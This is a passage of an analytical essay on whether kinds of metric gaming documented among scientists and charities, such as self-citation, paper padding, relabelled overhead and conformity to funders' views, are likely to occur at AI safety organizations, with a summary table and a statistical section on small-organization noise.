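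The system had also taken a lot of work, and many donors didn't find it useful. Staff often didn't either. 80,000 Hours replaced it with closer study of the most important cases and a stricter count of the rest. In its 2022 survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 met the stricter standard of having taken a different job or course, with at least a 30 percent chance that they would not have done so without it.

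80,000 Hours has recently been less candid about its problems. It published a minimal review of 2023 to mid-2025 and warned readers that the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly (80,000 Hours, 2025).

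## Which mechanisms carry over to AI safety organizations

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of metric gaming by AI safety organizations. The evidence is limited to a few organizations' accounts of their own mistakes, such as those of 80,000 Hours, and to what funders and grantees have written about each other. Gaming may be common but undocumented, because nobody has looked for it as closely as researchers have among Italian professors or American charities. For now, any prediction has to rest on an analogy with those fields.

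### The argument from analogy

A study in Tamil Nadu found that educating mothers made infants healthier, but a similar program in Bangladesh failed. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie suggest that the program failed there because mothers-in-law control the family's food (Weinberger 2014, *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of their book). They argue that showing a cause works in one place isn't enough to predict that it will work in another. The cause must also be able to play the same role in the new place, and whatever else it depends on must be present. For example, educating the mother-in-law won't help if the family has no food.

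For metric gaming, the argument goes like this:

1. Scientists and charities gamed metrics when their reward depended on the number, they could move the number more cheaply than they could do the real work, and the funder did not check.
2. People at AI safety organizations respond to rewards in much the same way.
3. The same three conditions hold for some metric in AI safety.
4. Therefore at least some AI safety organizations will game that metric.

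Collusion also requires willing partners.

The conditions work together. Let R be the reward for one more unit of the metric, w the cost of earning it through real work, g the cost of gaming it, and p the chance that the funder notices and withholds the reward. Gaming beats both real work and doing nothing when:

w − g > p × R, and (1 − p) × R > g

If an organization can earn a $10,000 reward either by doing the real work for $6,000 or by gaming the metric for $1,000, gaming saves it $5,000. Gaming is then the better choice as long as the chance of getting caught and losing the reward is below 50 percent. If getting caught costs the organization a $100,000 grant instead, the chance has to be below 5 percent. If nobody rewards the metric, the organization gains nothing by gaming it, however little that costs.

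The argument gives no estimate of how many organizations will game a metric or by how much, so even if the mechanism carries over to AI safety organizations, the 9.5 percent rise in self-citation among Italian professors can't be used to predict the size of the effect there.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, recommends comparing a mechanism in the two populations at the steps where it is most likely to differ. For example, to judge whether a substance that causes cancer in rats also does so in people, a toxicologist would compare how the two metabolize it. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) describes a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, which any such method has to overcome. Someone who knew enough about people to be sure that rats were a good model might not need to study the rats. The problem is milder here because many funders publish what they look for, so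 anyone can see whether they reward a number without first observing gaming. It is harder to tell from outside how carefully the funders check.

How broadly to describe the mechanism is also a matter of judgment. "Scientists inflate the citations that decide their promotions" hardly applies to AI safety organizations, while "people supply whatever decides their funding" applies to nearly everyone. Weinberger points out that a single successful study can't show which general description is right. The best support for the broader description is the experiment with Chinese civil servants, who shifted their effort toward a known evaluator even though the evaluator was giving an opinion, not counting anything.

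*Does this policy work here* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) also recommends looking for "derailers", conditions that stop a cause from producing its effect. A funder who reads the papers is a derailer for most kinds of padding.

### Self-citation and citation cartels

Self-citation probably won't carry over, because AI safety funders don't seem to reward citations. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, lists five criteria in its *Assessment Criteria*: impact, feasibility, neglectedness, risk of harm and cost-effectiveness. None of these is a citation count. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It asked for a 300-word expression of interest as the first step and encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. An h-index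 would be of little use for choosing among such applicants.

Some funders do look at publications. In a call for research on evaluating AI agents, the AI Safety Fund asked for applicants' previous publications as part of their track record, but was open to people without a track record. In a call for tools to improve high-stakes decisions, Coefficient Giving lists a publication record as one of several signs that a team can succeed, along with having built an app that many people use. Applicants can't lengthen their list of publications by citing their own work.

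The other conditions do hold. Citing one's own work takes almost no effort, and a funder glancing at a Google Scholar profile wouldn't notice. The conclusion that self-citation doesn't carry over therefore depends entirely on funders not counting citations, and one large funder could reverse it by setting a citation threshold. University researchers also need citations for promotion, so some who work on AI safety may pad their references even if their donors ignore citations.

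Citation cartels probably won't carry over either, for the same reason. If citations began to matter, cartels would be easy to organize because AI safety is a small field where many people know one another. A few dozen authors could shift the citation rankings, as seems to have happened in mathematics, and a funder would struggle to tell a cartel from a specialty whose researchers cite one another for legitimate reasons.

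Reputation matters more than citations in AI safety, so organizations might trade praise rather than citations. The closest thing to evidence is an account by someone who has worked in animal advocacy, which says that groups avoid telling funders about one another's failings for fear of seeming uncooperative. But withholding criticism is different from trading praise, and the behavior may not be typical of AI safety.

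### Payment per paper

No AI safety funder seems to pay by the paper, but grant renewals can create a similar incentive. If an organization gets its whole $500,000 budget from one funder, and one more paper raises its chance of renewal from 50 to 60 percent, that paper is worth $50,000 in expected funding. Chinese universities paid less than that, on average, for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* in 2016. The researcher who writes the AI safety paper doesn't receive a bonus, but on a team of five, their job may depend on the renewal.

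The same problem can arise with counts of things other than papers. 80,000 Hours set itself a target for career changes that favored quick ones, even though no contract paid it per change. That was before it concentrated on AI, but an AI safety training program that reports how many alumni found jobs is in much the same position.

The effect of paying per paper carries over in a changed form. Organizations shift effort toward work they can finish and show before their next funding application. A team might choose a benchmark that takes four months over a theoretical problem that takes two years and may produce no results. Outright fabrication is much less likely than in the paper-mill market, because a funder can read the paper and ask its authors about it.

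Long grants that don't depend on recent output would remove most of this pressure. If funders published scoring sheets that awarded points for papers or meetings per dollar, as one of their critics has proposed, they would come close to paying organizations per paper.

### Deadlines and staffing

British scientists published more papers just before a national assessment, and those papers were cited slightly less often. AI safety organizations have no common assessment date, but each has a date when its money runs out. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, funds projects of up to two years, according to its *Research Grants 2025* (2025). If an organization has to apply for its next grant four months before the current one ends, it has eight months of work to show from a one-year grant and 20 months from a two-year grant.

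Deadline effects should therefore carry over, but with each organization rushing at a different time. This also makes them hard to see, because the whole field's output doesn't jump in any single year. Funding that continues by default, with reviews at irregular times, would weaken the incentive to rush. A single annual round that supplied most of the field's money would bring back the British pattern, in which everyone rushes at once.

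The staffing tactics probably won't carry over. British universities left weaker researchers off their lists or moved them to teaching-only contracts because a formula averaged the scores of the staff they entered. AI safety funders don't seem to use such an average, and a funder considering a ten-person nonprofit can ask what each person does.

An applicant could still list a famous researcher as an adviser who then does almost no work. This takes little effort and could help wherever funders judge a team by its track record, but a funder can detect it by asking the researcher how many hours a week they plan to spend on the project. Staffing tactics would become worthwhile if a funder began scoring organizations on output per employee, because organizations could then raise their scores by moving people onto contracts that didn't count.

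### Misreported overhead

Overhead is one of the few numbers that AI safety funders have written rules about. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits indirect costs (overhead) to 10 percent of direct costs for universities and community colleges. It states no limit for other grantees, including the many AI safety organizations that are independent nonprofits. The Cooperative AI Foundation also allows at most 10 percent, and asks whether applicants have kept overhead to a minimum.

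Universities respond to such limits openly. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences wants at least 15 percent for indirect costs on most foundation grants. Its *Indirect Costs* explains how researchers can make up the difference when a funder pays less. One way is to charge the grant directly for things the university would normally pay for, such as rent, office supplies, administrators' salaries or part of the professor's own salary.

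If a project has $100,000 of direct costs, a funder that limits overhead to 10 percent of direct costs pays $10,000 of overhead, but Harvard wants $15,000. The professor can make up the difference by listing $5,000 of rent as a direct cost. The funder then pays $115,000 instead of $110,000 for a laboratory in the same rooms, and reported overhead is 9.5 percent of direct costs, still within the limit.

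This relabels costs but isn't deceptive, because Harvard publishes the policy and allows only charges that the funder's own guidelines permit. Coefficient defines indirect costs as costs that a grantee has not directly allocated to a specific project, which seems to let a university charge rent as a direct cost if it can be traced to the project. Whether a university meets the limit then depends as much on how carefully it assigns its costs as on how much it spends on administration.

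For university groups and other grantees with a limit, the mechanism therefore carries over in changed form. It mostly does not carry over to an independent nonprofit funded mainly by Coefficient, which would gain little by hiding overhead. That could change if funders extended the limits to such nonprofits, or if many more small donors began choosing by published overhead ratios. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, already has a broader limit. Its *Policy on indirect costs* sets a 10 percent limit on project grants to any partner organization, but exempts grants that fund an organization's whole operations.

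### Underinvestment in management

The starvation cycle depends on donors who dislike overhead. AI safety organizations get most of their money from institutions, which seem to mind overhead less than individual donors do. The largest of these institutions states no overhead limit for nonprofits. Pressure to cut overhead is therefore unlikely to leave most AI safety organizations short of accountants and managers.

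AI safety organizations may be short of managers for reasons unrelated to metrics. A group founded by researchers may prefer to hire another researcher, and a new organization may grow faster than its administration. No study seems to have measured how much AI safety organizations spend on management or whether it is enough.

This conclusion would reverse if funders replaced general support with project grants that cap overhead. Under a cap of 10% of direct costs, an organization with $900,000 in direct project costs could charge $90,000 for overhead. If it needed $180,000 to pay an operations manager, an accountant and the rent on shared space, it would have to find the other $90,000 elsewhere or go without. Harvard covers such shortfalls by diverting money from its other priorities, but a young nonprofit usually has no other money to use.

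### Conformity to the funder's views

Conformity to funders' opinions carries over most directly. A grantee can quickly change its stated opinion to match that of its largest funder, whose opinion may decide whether it survives, and nobody can check whether the agreement is sincere. As in Prendergast's model of yes men, the funder may never learn what the grantee really thinks.

The most credible testimony comes from Open Philanthropy, the main funder. It wrote in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* that when grantees hear it likes an idea, they occasionally come back with a major proposal to pursue it, even when they have good reasons to think the idea is bad. It also wrote that it got little pushback by default and worried that people were not telling it about its mistakes. A funder has little reason to exaggerate this problem, but the account covers all the cause areas Open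 Philanthropy funds and doesn't show how often the problem occurred in AI safety.

Open Philanthropy described several ways it tried to deal with this. Its program officers told grantees when a remark was only a passing thought, asked what people said informally about the funder, and needed approval before expressing strong interest in a proposal. But it also wanted to be open about what it was looking for so that applicants wouldn't waste their time, and applicants can more easily agree with a funder's views when it explains them clearly.

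Accounts from the other side are similar but less reliable. The adviser who proposed asking whether anyone could replace a main funder reports sitting in strategy meetings where organizations wondered what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. The adviser works across several causes and doesn't say whether these were AI safety organizations. Considering a funder's opinion is also ordinary prudence, and the adviser doesn't report that any organization changed its plan as a result.

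Someone who has worked at charities both inside and outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave stronger examples. One organization substantially changed its strategy after at most three sentences of written feedback from a funder, without talking to the funder first. Two organization leaders said they had moved heavily toward a funder's position without fully understanding the argument for it. The writer kept everyone anonymous and published the post as an unfinished draft, with very little confidence in it.

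In reply, the head of a charity funded mostly from outside the movement found it hard to believe that anyone deferred to funders like this. But the same person described large international charities that change their focus to follow new funding, which is a more familiar kind of conformity.

Critics have also accused the main funder of steering AI policy groups away from the political right. One wrote that groups would avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing all their funding. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the limits were much narrower than critics claimed, though Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, and Good Ventures later became willing to consider more of them. The exchange confirms that the funder had a preference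 grantees could respond to, but not that any of them did.

The grantmaker also wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. This is good evidence that the funder does not require agreement. Grantees may still keep quiet about smaller disagreements, particularly when they are unsure which ones matter.

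Another participant in these debates suggested that boards choose leaders whose beliefs suit the available funding, while people with other goals get frustrated and leave. This selection would produce agreement with funders even if nobody flattered them, and none of this testimony shows whether the agreement comes from selection or flattery.

Funders can measure how much pressure their grantees feel to conform. The Trump Foundation, an Israeli education funder unconnected with the US president, published the results of a survey that asked grantees how much pressure they felt to change their priorities to get its money. The *Memo of Key Findings and Recommendations* (2022) reports that the pressure was unusually high and had grown. Grantees who rated it at five or more on a seven-point scale also rated the foundation's impact on their fields and organizations significantly lower, though unhappy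 grantees may rate a funder lower on everything. Open Philanthropy wrote that it periodically sent its grantees a survey they could answer anonymously, but its account gives no results.

Conformity would be less of a problem if several funders of similar size held different views and judged independently. It would also help if the main funder gave long grants whether or not grantees agreed with it, or if events showed fairly soon who had been right.

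### The verdicts together

| Mechanism | Carries over? | Deciding fact | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | No | Funders don't seem to count citations | A large funder with a citation threshold |
| Citation cartels | No | The same, although partners would be easy to find | The same |
| Payment per paper | In changed form | Recent output can affect renewal | Long grants that don't depend on recent output |
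| Deadline tactics | In changed form | Each organization's money runs out on its own date | Funding that continues by default |
| Staffing tactics | No | No formula averages over staff, and funders can question a small team | Scores for output per employee |
| Misreported overhead | In changed form where a limit applies; otherwise mostly no | The largest funder limits overhead only for universities and community colleges | Removing the limits, or extending them to nonprofits |
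| Underinvestment in management | No | Most money comes from institutions, and the largest states no limit for nonprofits | Capped project grants in place of general support |
| Conformity to the funder's views | Yes | One funder's opinion can decide an organization's survival, and nobody can check sincerity | Several large funders with independent views |

### What small size does

Counts are unreliable for small organizations even when nobody games them. Suppose an organization's true rate is a steady six papers a year and the papers arrive at random. The number in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution:

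P(k papers) = e⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ ÷ k!

An organization that averages six papers a year has a 28.5 percent chance of four or fewer in a given year and a 25.6 percent chance of eight or more. It will therefore look at least a third worse or better than it is in about 54 percent of years. For a large institute that averages 60 papers, a difference of at least a third would occur in only about 1 percent of years.

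A funder that rewards the highest count will mostly reward luck. If ten organizations each have a true average of six papers a year, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will publish ten or more in a given year. That organization will probably publish fewer the next year, which may look as if success had reduced its effort.

One year's paper count is an imprecise measure of a small team's productivity under any plausible pattern of publication. Papers don't arrive entirely at random, so yearly counts may vary more than the formula implies if several papers are due for the same conference, or less if the team plans two papers per person.

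Random variation in output also makes gaming hard to detect. If the organization splits one paper in two every year, its average rises from six papers a year to seven, but the yearly count typically varies by about 2.4 papers in either direction by chance. Even someone who knew that the rate without splitting was six would need about 24 years of counts before the extra papers amounted to twice the normal random variation in the total. However, a funder who read the seven papers might notice the split in an afternoon.

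Overhead ratios jump for similar reasons. An organization with five researchers and one operations manager, all on the same pay, has an overhead ratio of about 17 percent if it has no other costs. Hiring an accountant at the same pay raises the ratio to about 29 percent. At a charity with 200 employees, the same hire would barely change the ratio.

### Objections

Funders may reward metrics without writing them down, and applicants may guess what those metrics are. Gaming depends on what applicants believe, so they may try to raise their citation counts even if the funder's listed criteria don't mention citations. An applicant can notice that most funded applicants had published at well-known conferences and conclude that publishing there is what counts. The applicant could be wrong, since a funder that cared only about good research might choose the same people.

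This objection strengthens the case for expecting people to shift effort toward papers and fashionable topics. It gives less reason to expect self-citation, because a list of successful applicants shows much more about their subjects and employers than about their h-index. Having to guess which numbers matter also makes gaming them less attractive. If someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a number matters, raising it should be worth only 30 percent as much to them as it would be if they were certain.

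Caring about a cause does not always keep people from gaming metrics. In Chan and Zhang's experiment, people who cared about a charity still sometimes inflated its program ratio. People who work on AI safety often care a great deal about the cause, and an employee who believes that their organization is helping to prevent a catastrophe can easily see a flattering report as a minor compromise to keep it open.

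Commitment probably prevents some gaming. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has a strong reason not to spend a year on papers they know are useless. But commitment only deters work that staff recognize as useless, so they can still overestimate their own results, as 80,000 Hours did, or persuade themselves that their funder's favorite project is the best one.

A better objection is that the main funders read the work themselves and know the people who do it. This is largely why padding and fabrication should be rarer in AI safety than in fields where funders rely on counts. But a grantmaker who receives 30 applications a year, with three papers behind each, would need 360 hours, about a fifth of a working year, to spend four hours on every paper. The grantmaker could read only the finalists' papers that closely, and applicants rejected at the 300-word stage may never have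 their papers read.

Readers also can't see what a group chose to leave out, which was a weakness of the British assessments. They are even less likely to notice conformity, since a careful reader who already holds a view may find a well-argued paper in its favor especially convincing.

The field may also gain many new donors who made their money at AI companies. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and new donors without their help may judge organizations by whatever is easy to compare, such as papers, alumni placed in jobs, money raised from others or overhead. The conclusions about self-citation and overhead depend on funders' current rules, so they could be out of date within a few years.

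Having more donors should weaken conformity if they reach their own conclusions, but it won't do much if they mostly follow the largest funder's recommendations or hire the same evaluators. Donors whose wealth depends on the same few companies might also share a view on how strictly governments should regulate them. A research group with 20 such donors could then be under as much pressure to agree with them as a group with a single funder.
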